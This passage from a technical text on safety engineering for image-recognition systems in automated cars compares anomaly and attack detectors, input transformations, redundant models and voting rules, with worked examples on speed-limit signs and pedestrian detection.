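Here *h* is the average number of splits over all trees, *n* is the number of training samples per tree, *H* is the harmonic number, and *c(n)* is the number of splits a typical sample needs. For 256 samples, *c* is about 10.2. An image that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76. The team sets the threshold above 0.5 by counting false alarms.

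Pitale and colleagues describe a monitor by Luan and colleagues that applies isolation forests and the local outlier factor to one or more hidden layers. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector on any layer flags an outlier. It starts with the last layers, which have fewer neurons and so take less time to check.

Pitale and colleagues also cover detectors of distribution shift, which compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. These detectors need many images, so they cannot filter individual frames. They can show that a car has moved to a region with different signs and that the model may need retraining.

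### Detectors of manipulated inputs

A detector of manipulated inputs looks for traces of deliberate alteration. Pitale and colleagues describe a method that extracts and compares edges from different outputs computed from the same image, such as a map of object types and a map of distances. The edges of a real car should appear in the same place in both maps, and an attack on one output often breaks that match. Another method is a statistical test for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a classifier on many different images. This test runs at least 100 times faster than an earlier detector for the same attack.

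The threshold is harder to set here. A team can measure false alarms on ordinary images as before, but the miss rate it measures applies only to the attacks it tried. An attacker who knows the detector can look for an alteration that scores just below the threshold.

Some defences are designed to repair the image instead of rejecting it. GuardAI's *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (2026) covers "purification", which is meant to remove the manipulation before the model runs, and methods for recovering from adversarial patches (printed patterns designed to mislead a detector). Both act as transforming filters, so a team must also check how they affect clean images.

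### Combining detectors by vote

Pitale and colleagues propose running several detectors and voting on whether the input is safe to use. They give two rules for three detectors. "One out of three" (1oo3) stops the input if any detector raises an alarm, and "two out of three" (2oo3) stops it only if at least two do.

Suppose each detector stops 2% of good images and misses 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. The 1oo3 rule misses a bad image only if all three detectors miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. The error rates of the 2oo3 rule follow the same formula as those of a vote among three models.

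| Rule | Good images stopped | Bad images missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2% | 20% |
| 1oo3 | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| 2oo3 | 0.12% | 10.4% |

For the dashboard display, which can safely go blank, 1oo3 looks like the better choice. An automated car that has to slow down at every alarm may need 2oo3, or 1oo3 with a requirement that alarms persist over several frames. Bosch describes handing control to a deterministic fallback, such as a physics-based estimator, as one possible response to an alarm.

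Independence is as doubtful for detectors as it is for models. An isolation forest and a local outlier factor that read the same activations depend on the same network. If that network produces the same activations for an unknown sign as for a familiar one, both detectors will miss it. Using different mathematical expressions, which Pitale and colleagues suggest may make detectors diverse, doesn't remove this shared dependence. If half of each detector's misses are common to all three, 1oo3 misses about 10% of bad images instead of 0.8%.

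A safer combination uses different sources of evidence, for example a sharpness check on the pixels, an isolation forest on one model's activations and a reject class in another model. Pitale and colleagues exclude Mahalanobis distance and the manipulation detectors from the vote because they see no separate diagnostic output in them. Excluding them seems too strict, since a team can turn almost any score into a yes or no with a threshold.

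The team also has to write down exactly which voting rule it uses. While discussing majority voting, Pitale and colleagues give an example in which two detectors accept an input, one strongly objects, and the system rejects it. This is closer to a one-out-of-three (1oo3) rule, where a single objection is enough to reject an input, and its false alarm rate is very different from that of majority voting.

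### What a transforming filter must preserve

Let *a(x)* be the right answer for image *x*, and *t* the transformation. For a classifier, the condition is

*a(t(x)) = a(x)*

Mirroring a "turn left" sign breaks it, and a model that reads the mirrored image perfectly will then contradict the other channels every time.

The system can sometimes use a transformation that changes the correct answer if it corrects the output afterwards. For example, it could swap "left" and "right" in the output of the mirrored channel. This doesn't work for speed limits, because a mirrored 20 is not a real sign. Object detectors routinely need a correction because their output includes positions. If the filter shifts the image five pixels to the right, the system has to move the detected boxes five pixels back.

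Whether a transformation is safe also depends on its strength and on the size of the sign in the picture. The settings below come from the sample configuration of DIVRED, a tool for running a detector on altered copies of an image.

| Transformation | DIVRED setting | How it can fail on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | None needed | Reverses arrows and makes digits unreadable |
| Shift | 5 pixels | Cuts off a sign at the edge of the image |
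| Random noise | Standard deviation 10 | Hides the digits of a distant sign |
| Blur | 5 × 5 pixels | Makes a small 20 look like a 70 |
| Gamma (brightness curve) | 1.5 | Loses detail in shadows or bright areas |
| Pixel dropout | 5% of pixels | Breaks up thin strokes |
| Scaling | Not in the tool | Shrinking merges the digits |

A transformation that preserves the right answer can still make a poor filter if the model performs badly on the transformed input. An upside-down car is still a car, but a detector trained on few upside-down cars will often miss it.

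*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) traces the idea of varying the input to Ammann and Knight, who in 1988 used "data diversity", representing the same logical input in different ways to expose errors. The paper applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, by varying the kind of input, the prompt or the vision-language model. Rewording alone may not be enough, since it made almost no difference when Nogueira and colleagues tried it on programs written by AI.

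In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a known rule that links a change in the input to a change in the output. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025) use these relations in redundant systems in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*. Writing each filter's rule as a metamorphic relation gives an assessor a specific property to test.

### DIVRED: one model, several altered images

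Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed DIVRED to get diversity from a single trained model. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) implements it for YOLOv4, an object detector. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user picks two transformations for DMR or three for TMR. One of them can be "none", which leaves the image as it is.
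2. The same network, with the same weights, runs once on each version of the image.
3. The tool undoes any change of position, so that boxes from a flipped or shifted image line up with the original.
4. It merges the detections by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. (Matching the detected objects across channels belongs to the decision function.)

Input filters can help against hardware faults. If a chip's multiplier gives a wrong result for certain pairs of numbers, two identical runs on that chip multiply the same pairs and make the same mistakes, so the comparison passes. With a little noise added to one image, the runs multiply different pairs, and the fault will probably affect them differently. The noise also makes healthy runs differ slightly in their numbers, so the system has to use semantic comparison.

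An altered input can also expose model errors, because even a deterministic model may produce different outputs for *t(x)* and *x*. If the evening image of the 20 sign lies close to the boundary between "20" and "70", a small change in contrast may move it to the correct side. But if the model was trained on data that wrongly labelled this kind of sign as 70, a harmless transformation is unlikely to correct the error.

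The experiments used pictures with people and vehicles from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and road scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. The detector had to find both people and vehicles in the COCO pictures, but only vehicles in the KITTI scenes. The tool can run one, two or three inferences per image and scores the results by mean average precision.

To simulate hardware faults, the tool corrupts a random operation in a random layer of the network. In one mode, the fault affects a single run. In the other, a fault occurs in the same operation in every run, which imitates a common-cause failure. The second mode is a harder test because it can make ordinary replication fail completely.

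*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, the conference paper on the method, claims protection against both random hardware faults and model inaccuracies. The tool's documentation gives no detection rates, but the tool includes a fault injector and a scoring script that a team can use to measure coverage for its own detector. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a longer 2025 journal article on the method.

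DIVRED saves no inferences compared with DMR or TMR, since it still runs the network two or three times. It also runs all the versions on one graphics processor by default, so a failure that stops the processor stops them all. The injected faults affect only calculations inside the network, so the tests don't cover a fault that feeds the wrong image to all runs.

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* describes DiverseAV, which gets varied inputs directly from the camera by giving two copies of a driving agent different frames from the same stream. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a large difference between the outputs points to a hardware fault. The method is less effective at detecting model errors, because a sign that is hard to read in one frame is usually hard to read in the next.

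### Feature squeezing and attackers who know the filter

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017 to detect manipulated images. The method simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the model on both the original and the simplified version. The model should recognise a real 20 sign in both. A computed disturbance often depends on tiny pixel differences that the simplification removes, so the two results can differ.

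The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives the original image 0.90 for "70", 0.08 for "20" and 0.02 for the rest, and the simplified image 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60, out of a maximum of 2. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the image, so a transforming filter and a comparison together act as a gating filter.

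The early results looked good because the attacks targeted the model alone. Later, attackers who knew about the simplification included it in their calculations and looked for images that gave the same wrong answer before and after it. Feature squeezing shared this problem with many other defences. *Adversarial Attacks Neutralization via Data Set Randomization* (2023) notes that stronger attacks have overcome many proposed defences, including input transformation and detection.

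NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* describes a defence that makes the input transformation unpredictable by combining up to 25 random image changes. Under attack, the right class was among the model's five best guesses 57.1% of the time, 24 times as often as with earlier defences. But a safety function that must give one answer cannot use a list of five. Random filters also make failures harder to reproduce, unless the system records the random values it used.

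A transforming filter should count as protection against attacks in a safety case only if the testers knew the filter and tried to get round it.

### Altered copies or separate cameras

A filtered copy of an image contains no evidence that the original lacks. If mud hides a sign in the original, the sign is hidden in every copy. A second camera can supply the missing evidence, but its image is harder to compare with the first camera's.

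The tool can exactly reverse a five-pixel shift because every object in the image moved by the same amount. Moving the camera sideways shifts near objects more than distant ones and hides some objects behind others. To line up the boxes, the system needs the distance to each object.

Nagao and Machida compared extra cameras with extra models in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. Their input-diverse system ran YOLOv8n on images from up to five cameras, with 2,000 images per camera. Their model-diverse system ran up to five detectors on the images from the centre camera.

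#### Counting errors object by object

For image *x*, let *Eᵢ(x)* be the set of objects that version *i* gets wrong, either by missing them or by reporting something that is not there. Let *O(x)* be the set of all real and reported objects, and *S* the set of images. The object-level versions of Cov and Cer are then

*Cov_OD = 1 − (1/|S|) Σ |E₁(x) ∩ E₂(x) ∩ … | / |O(x)|*

*Cer_OD = 1 − (1/|S|) Σ |E₁(x) ∪ E₂(x) ∪ … | / |O(x)|*

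The bars mean "number of", and an image with no objects adds no error. Cov_OD subtracts the errors that all versions share, and Cer_OD subtracts every error that at least one version makes.

Suppose two detectors look at a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. The older measures count a whole image as wrong if it contains any error, so both values would be 0.

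Cov_OD can rise even when a new version finds nothing useful. Suppose a detector finds 8 of 10 objects, for a Cov_OD of 0.80. A second detector finds the same 8 and also reports 5 objects that don't exist. The number of shared errors is still 2, but *O(x)* has grown to 15, so Cov_OD rises to 0.87. Voting might remove the 5 false objects, but it cannot recover the 2 that both detectors missed.

#### What the cameras and models added

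The last three columns of the table show mean average precision when the system keeps objects found by any version, by at least half of the versions, or by all of them.

| System | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Any | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre camera, one model | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Three cameras, one model | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Five cameras, one model | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
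| Centre camera, three models | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Centre camera, five models | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Three models on one camera had a higher Cov_OD than five cameras with one model and scored better under every rule. On its own, the centre camera scored 0.522, while the cameras 30 cm from it scored 0.394 and 0.385, and those 60 cm away scored 0.206 and 0.243.

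Geometry could explain much of that drop. Nagao and Machida counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. If a camera moves sideways by a distance *b*, the box around an object of width *w* shifts by *b/w* of its own width, however far away the object is. The overlap falls below half of the combined area once the shift exceeds a third of the box's width. A 30 cm move therefore makes the box count as wrong for anything narrower than 90 cm, including most pedestrians, and a 60 cm move does so for anything narrower than 1.8 metres, about the width of a car.

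This calculation applies if nobody corrects the boxes for the camera's position. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to displaced and hidden objects. A system that measured distance and lined up the views might do much better.

#### Choosing versions with the two metrics

Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of their seven detectors. Across the triples, the correlation between Cov_OD and the score was 0.72 when the system kept objects that any version found, and 0.41 when it required all three to agree. They recommend the more permissive rules when Cov_OD is high or far above Cer_OD, and requiring all versions to agree when Cer_OD is high.

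The second half of that advice has weaker support, since Cer_OD correlated with the unanimous score at only 0.47. The 35 triples also reuse the same seven detectors, so they are not independent tests. Choosing by Cov_OD alone can lead to the wrong pair. FCOS and SSD had the highest Cov_OD of any pair but together scored at most 0.551, less than the best single detector.

### A procedure for selecting filters

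A team can choose its filters in the following order, using labelled images that include the conditions it worries about:

1. Run the unfiltered model and collect the images it misreads. If most of them are blurred or overexposed, start with a quality check. If they look ordinary, a gating filter will not help much.
2. Apply each candidate transformation and have people read the results, especially the smallest signs and the pairs that are dangerous to confuse. Remove any transformation that changes or hides the right answer.
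3. Run the model on the transformed images. Count how many wrong answers became right, how many right answers became wrong, and how many stayed wrong.
4. Add the filter that most reduces the undetected errors of the whole system within the allowed abstention rate, then repeat with the remaining candidates. (PolygraphMR chooses its preprocessors by a similar greedy search.)
5. Set the gating thresholds with the full system running, because the vote may already catch some of the bad images.
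6. Confirm the choice on fresh images. Trying many filters on one test set will make some look good by luck.

An invented example shows why step 3 needs all three counts. The original model misreads 500 of 10,000 images. The team compares it with a second channel, which runs the same model on filtered images. The system outputs a result only when both channels agree.

| Filter on the second channel | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Both channels wrong | Only one channel wrong |
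|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast change | 150 | 250 | 350 | 400 |
| One-pixel shift | 10 | 10 | 490 | 20 |
| Heavy blur | 200 | 2,500 | 300 | 2,700 |

The contrast change is the most useful of the three filters, although it makes the second channel less accurate than the first, with 600 errors instead of 500. It reduces the errors shared by both channels from 500 to 350 and causes 400 abstentions. Heavy blur removes another 50 shared errors but adds 2,300 abstentions.

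The blur removes evidence, which is the first symptom of a bad filter. Average accuracy can hide this loss if most test signs are large and close. The team should report results separately for distant signs and for pairs such as 20 and 70.

A filter that all channels share is another warning sign. It may not appear on the design drawing as a filter. Most systems resize the camera image before any model runs, and if that step blurs the digits, every channel receives blurred digits. The team should trace the image from the sensor to each model and list every step that the channels have in common.

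If the channels agree on every image, including those the original model misreads, the filter is probably too weak to reveal model errors. It may also be disconnected, for example because a software mistake sends the unaltered image to both channels. Comparing the pixels at each model's input shows whether this has happened. If a filter is meant only to expose hardware faults, the channels should always agree on healthy hardware, so the team has to inject faults to test whether the filter works.

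## Designing the decision function

Once the filters and models have run, the decision function turns three sets of class probabilities into one speed limit or an abstention. Different voting rules can produce different results from the same probabilities.

### Four rules on the same outputs

The table below is an invented example with three images of a 20 sign. It uses the weights that Gao and colleagues computed for their three classifiers, in which the most reliable classifier has the largest weight.

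| Image | Channel | Weight | "20" | "70" | "30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.126 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | B | 0.301 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 1 | C | 0.573 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | A | 0.126 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | B | 0.301 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2 | C | 0.573 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | 0.126 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | B | 0.301 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | C | 0.573 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

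Majority voting requires at least two of the three channels to agree on the top class, and unanimity requires all three. A confidence-thresholded majority also requires two, but counts only votes with a probability of at least 0.80. Weighted soft voting multiplies each channel's probabilities by its weight, adds the results for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. For image 1, the sum for "20" is 0.126 × 0.40 + 0.301 × 0.44 + 0.573 × 0.90 = 0.70, compared with 0.26 for "70".

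| Rule | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70, wrong | 20, right | 70, wrong |
| Unanimity | Abstains | Abstains | 70, wrong |
| Majority with confidence threshold | Abstains | 20, right | Abstains |
| Weighted soft voting | 20, right | 70, wrong | 70, wrong |

On image 1, "70" has only a slight lead in channels A and B, but majority voting counts each as a full vote. Weighted soft voting classifies this image correctly because C gives "20" a high probability. On image 2, C gives a wrong class a high probability, and its large weight makes weighted soft voting choose that class even though A and B are correct. All three channels make the same mistake on image 3, so even a unanimity rule accepts the wrong result.

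The confidence threshold makes no errors here, but it would if two channels gave "70" a probability of 0.95. PolygraphMR uses two thresholds, one for confidence and one for the number of matching votes.

Weighted soft voting can also abstain if the team sets a minimum for the winning sum. A minimum of 0.65 would keep the right answer on image 1 and reject the wrong ones on images 2 and 3. This value works so well because it was picked after seeing the results, so a real team has to set the minimum on one group of images and test it on another.

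### How the fallback sets the balance

A stricter rule reduces undetected errors but makes the system abstain more often. The acceptable number of abstentions depends on what happens after each one.

Suppose a wrong speed limit causes 100 units of harm, an abstention causes *a* units, and a right answer causes none. If an answer is right with probability *p*, issuing it causes an expected harm of 100(1 − *p*). The system should then answer only if

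*p > 1 − a/100*

A blank dashboard display does little harm, so *a* might be 1, and the system should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. If the car has to brake sharply every time the system abstains, *a* might be 20, and 80% is enough. A better fallback, such as a map of speed limits, lowers *a* and lets the team use a stricter rule.

Researchers call the ability to abstain a "reject option". According to *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025), Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections in early work, and Geifman and El-Yaniv later showed that a threshold on the largest softmax probability can guarantee a chosen error rate with high probability. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover a kind of fog that the team never recorded. The formula above also requires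 calibrated probabilities. If answers with a probability of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the team has to correct the probabilities before using the formula.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, compares how different industries handle abstentions, which it calls omissions. A car can occasionally abstain from classifying a road sign if it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards. Railway systems exchange messages in regular cycles, and several cycles without an answer lead to a safe stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its other systems have to continue without the answer.

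### Measuring what an abstention rule stops

A rule that abstains on every image makes no errors, so the error rate alone cannot show whether a rule is good. Zoppi and colleagues separate useful abstentions from unnecessary ones:

*ε = ε_w + φ_m* and *φ = φ_m + φ_c*

The original classifier's error rate is *ε*, and *ε_w* is the rate of errors the decision rule does not stop. The abstention rate *φ* is the sum of *φ_m*, the rate at which the rule stops wrong answers, and *φ_c*, the rate at which it stops right ones. The ratio *φ_m/ε* is the share of errors stopped, and *φ_m/φ* is the share of abstentions that stopped a wrong answer.

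The tests covered several ways for a single classifier to abstain. One uses a second classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs, another uses a threshold on the output probability, and a third abstains if either check fails. The results below are for tables of sensor or network data.

| Task and classifier | Check | Errors before | Errors after | Abstentions | Useful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
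| Equipment failures, random forest | Input | 12.57% | 0.12% | 12.53% | 99% |
| Network attacks, random forest | Input and output | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% |
| Network attacks, random forest | Output, threshold 0.8 | 12.33% | 12.31% | 0.12% | 24% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Output, threshold 0.8 | 24.47% | 1.70% | 62.12% | 37% |

The first result is close to ideal, but the test was probably easy. About 12% of the test data came from a type of failure that the researchers had removed from the training set. That share nearly matches the error rate, so the input check may have had only one unfamiliar pattern to recognise.

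The last two rows show why a team cannot copy a threshold from one model to another. On the same data, a threshold of 0.8 had almost no effect on the random forest but made logistic regression reject most of its inputs. Zoppi and colleagues got more balanced results when they set each classifier's threshold to reject about 15% of validation data.

#### A cascade that can refuse

A system can also try another model before it abstains. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues arranged three models in a cascade to classify German road signs. A separate network, the meta-classifier, estimates whether the first model will be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses that model's answer. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, trained on the images that the first stage rejected, and if the second stage also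 rejects it, to a third. The system abstains if the last meta-classifier rejects the image too.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Cascade with abstention | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Cascade forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The cascade abstained on 3,533 of the 12,630 test images. When Aldomà and colleagues forced the last model to classify these images, it got 412 right and 3,121 wrong, so 88% of the abstentions prevented an error.

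Even so, 11% of the answers the cascade gave were wrong. Its models were very small networks. EfficientNetB0, which Gao and colleagues tested on half of the same test images, got about 1.9% wrong without abstaining. The cascade shows that a reject option can work well for weak models, but a team should first test how well a better single model performs.

### Two networks that must agree

The simplest voting system that can abstain is two-out-of-two, which gives an answer only if both channels match. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested it on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard and fairly easy dataset. They used fully connected and convolutional networks with only one or two bits for each weight and activation. They made several versions of each design by reducing the precision in different ways.

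| Channels | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (1-bit weights, 2-bit activations) alone | 98.49% | 1.51% | – |
| Convolutional (1-bit, 1-bit) alone | 99.58% | 0.42% | – |
| Convolutional (2-bit, 2-bit) alone | 99.61% | 0.39% | – |
| Two fully connected (1-bit, 1-bit and 1-bit, 2-bit) | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional (1-bit, 1-bit and 1-bit, 2-bit) | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
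| Two convolutional (1-bit, 1-bit and 2-bit, 2-bit) | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% |
| Fully connected (1-bit, 2-bit) and convolutional (1-bit, 1-bit) | 98.31% | 0.17% | 1.52% |

Changing only the precision did little for the fully connected networks, which still made the same mistake on 112 images. Pairing one of them with a convolutional network reduced the shared mistakes to 17, the lowest count of any pair. Two convolutional networks shared 21 mistakes but abstained less than a third as often. A difference of four errors in 10,000 is too small to justify 106 more abstentions unless a larger test confirms it.

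Every pair of networks was right less often than either network alone, because each network recognised some digits that the other missed. Doran and Reif had naively expected a pair to be right as often as its weaker member, which would happen if the stronger network recognised every digit that the weaker one did.

They also tried adding the two networks' class scores and picking the class with the highest total, a form of soft voting that always gives an answer. Two-out-of-two voting had left 37 images undecided for a pair of convolutional networks, one with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations and the other with 2-bit values throughout. Adding the scores got 28 of these images right and 9 wrong, which raised the total errors from 25 to 34. The extra correct answers might make this method worthwhile for a display, but the extra errors may be unacceptable in a safety function.

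### Weights based on the danger of each mistake

Ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally. Gao and colleagues instead weight their classifiers by how dangerous their mistakes are, using a version of failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method for ranking risks. The calculation has four steps:

1. They give each possible confusion between two signs a severity of 0 (harmless), 1 (minor) or 10 (may cause a serious accident).
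2. They run each classifier on half of the German test set, 6,315 images, and find how often it makes each confusion.
3. They multiply each confusion's frequency by its severity and add up the results to get the classifier's risk score.
4. They give each classifier a weight proportional to 1 divided by its risk score, and scale the weights to add up to 1.

The published safety scores, which equal 1/(1 + risk), imply risk scores of about 0.087 for AlexNet, 0.036 for VGG16 and 0.019 for EfficientNetB0. These risk scores give weights of 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573, respectively.

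The choice of 10 for a serious confusion is a judgement, and a different number would change the weights. Each classifier also has a single weight for all signs, so AlexNet would have the least influence on a decision between 20 and 70 even if it were the best at telling them apart.

Gao and colleagues compared the voting rules on the other half of the test set. They then repeated the comparison with a new random split and with images manipulated by two methods, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes the pixels in one step, in the direction that increases the model's error. PGD takes many smaller steps and is much more damaging. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the number of serious confusions among 6,315 images.

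| System | Normal images | FGSM, strength 0.03 | PGD, strength 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% (16) | 97.32% (22) | 55.47% (118) |
| Majority, AlexNet if no majority | 97.89% (16) | 97.66% (15) | 61.74% (338) |
| Weighted voting on classes | 98.16% (16) | 97.82% (22) | 60.74% (62) |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.34% (15) | 98.07% (13) | 61.85% (66) |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.35% (14) | 98.15% (15) | 62.20% (48) |

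On normal images, weighted soft voting was only slightly better than the best single model. The result was more favourable on the first split, where serious confusions fell from 17 to 11, but both differences involve just a few images.

Weighted voting on classes brought no gain on normal images because EfficientNetB0's weight is above one half, so the other two models can never outvote it. On the second split, the weighted vote gave the same results as EfficientNetB0 alone. Before adopting a set of weights, a team should check that no channel decides every vote alone. Weighted soft voting partly avoids this problem, because the other two channels can still change the result when EfficientNetB0's probabilities are close together. Gao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest weights. The suggested weights were more even (0.206, 0.375 and 0.419) and gave soft voting slightly higher accuracy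 on normal images (98.61%), with the same 14 serious confusions.

Majority voting probably made so many serious confusions under PGD (338) because of its tie-break. When the three models all differed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model, which made 539 serious confusions under the same attack. If the system had abstained instead, it might have avoided many of these errors. The study therefore does not show whether majority voting with abstention is safer than weighted soft voting.

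The comparison with single models under attack is also uncertain. Weighted voting should give the same outputs as EfficientNetB0 on manipulated images too, yet it scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47%. Most likely, the two were tested on different manipulated images. Either way, a system that misreads 38% of signs under attack needs other protection.

### Removing outputs before the vote

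A decision function can discard suspicious outputs before it counts votes. Matsuda, Machida and Lo (2026), in *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation*, tried this with models that suggest which library functions a programmer should call and in what order. The models are much less reliable on rarely used functions, so a gating filter first rejects 51.6% of requests as likely to need one. The remaining requests go to three or five models. An output filter then removes any suggestion that contains a rare function, and the system takes a majority vote among the rest.

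Matsuda and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that were right and the share of requests rejected. Converting these to counts makes the systems easier to compare.

| System | Answers per 1,000 requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no filters | 1,000 | 463 | 537 |
| Three models, no output filter | 319 | 264 | 55 |
| Three models, output filter | 193 | 162 | 31 |
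| Five models, no output filter | 310 | 258 | 52 |
| Five models, output filter | 276 | 168 | 108 |

With three models, the output filter raised the accuracy of accepted answers only from 82.7% to 83.8%, and the system lost 102 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones. With five models, the filter reduced the number of right answers and doubled the number of wrong ones.

A filter can cause this if it removes votes that would have blocked a wrong majority. Another filter, which removes suggestions containing functions with no test record, lowered the five-model system's rejection rate from 69.0% to 67.2%. Removing a suggestion cannot add a vote to any other, so the system must have needed fewer votes to answer when fewer suggestions were left.

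Suppose three channels read a traffic sign as 20, 20 and 70, and an output filter discards both 20s because the images look too dark. The 70 is then the only vote left and wins. To prevent this, the rule should require two matching votes out of the original three, however many outputs the filter discards.

Matsuda and colleagues also tried using the suggestion with the best past record when there was no majority. With three models and no output filter, this gave about 22 more answers per 1,000 requests, but only about 3 of them were right. In the digit experiment, though, adding the scores resolved most disagreements correctly. A team can test a tie-break for its own models by checking how often it is right in cases without a majority.

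### Voting on objects instead of classes

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. For a semantic comparison of two lists, the decision function first determines which boxes refer to the same object, usually by their overlap:

*IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover*

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A common rule treats two boxes as marking the same object if their IoU is at least 0.5.

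The voting method in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* groups boxes that overlap and have the same class. For a safety function, it may be better to group them by overlap alone and vote on the class afterwards. If boxes must also have the same class, and one channel labels a person in the road "pedestrian", another "cyclist" and the third misses them, each label gets one vote and a majority rule removes both, even though two channels detected the person.

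#### A pedestrian in one channel of three

Suppose three channels process a street scene with a parked car and a pedestrian, and output these boxes, in pixels:

| Object | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | "Car", x 300–420, y 80–160 | "Car", x 306–426, y 80–160 | "Van", x 300–420, y 84–164 |
| Pedestrian | "Pedestrian", x 100–140, y 50–150, confidence 0.62 | Nothing | Nothing |

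**Matching.** The vehicle boxes in A and B share 114 × 80 = 9,120 square pixels and together cover 10,080, so their IoU is 0.90. The other pairs have IoUs of 0.90 and 0.82, and all three boxes form one group. The pedestrian's box forms its own group.

**Existence.** The vehicle appears in all three channels, so it passes any voting rule. The pedestrian appears in one, so it passes only if the rule accepts objects that appear in a single channel.

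The vehicle's class gets two votes for "car" and one for "van", so the system reports a car. It could instead report "vehicle" if the difference between a car and a van doesn't affect how the automated car should drive.

**Position.** The decision function can take the median of each edge, which puts the car at x 300–420 and y 80–160. *OBBStacking* (2022) describes two alternatives. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes the others, and weighted boxes fusion averages the position and size of all the boxes. An average uses more information, but one badly placed box shifts it more than it shifts a median.

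Under majority voting, the system reports the car and omits the pedestrian. The omission is an undetected error because the system does not abstain and the vehicle treats the space without a bounding box as free. Unanimity is the strictest rule for traffic signs but the most dangerous for detecting people, because it omits a person whenever any one of the redundant functions misses them.

To show the size of the effect, we assume that each channel misses 10% of pedestrians and reports a non-existent one in 1% of frames, and that these errors are independent.

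| Rule for existence | Pedestrians missed | Frames with a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The channels will share some errors in practice, so the first two rules would miss more people than this. At 30 frames a second, the "any channel" rule would also produce nearly one false pedestrian per second, and the car cannot brake for each one. A workable compromise is for the car to slow down when one channel detects a pedestrian in its path, and brake fully if the detection persists for several frames or a second channel also detects the pedestrian. The car can still use the majority rule for other objects, such as a parked car well away from its path.

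The decision function should also receive low-confidence boxes. Channel B may have detected the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.45 and dropped it because its limit was 0.50. Combined with A's 0.62, that weak detection would be useful evidence. A confidence limit can also create false disagreements when the outputs of identical models are compared semantically. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* gives a minimum confidence as an example of a semantic criterion, but with a limit of 0.50, a harmless difference between 0.49 and 0.51 would count as a disagreement.

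Matching boxes by IoU can fail for small objects. If a distant pedestrian's box is 10 pixels wide and two channels place it 4 pixels apart, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. The system treats the boxes as two people with one vote each, and majority voting deletes both. A lower IoU limit for small boxes, or a limit on the distance between their centres, reduces this problem.

### When the voter itself fails

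All the channels feed into the decision function, so a fault there can undo the benefit of having three. If the voter fails with probability *v* and the vote would otherwise fail with probability *r*, the total is

*v + (1 − v)r*

More channels can reduce *r*, but not *v*. The voter therefore has to be much more reliable than the models.

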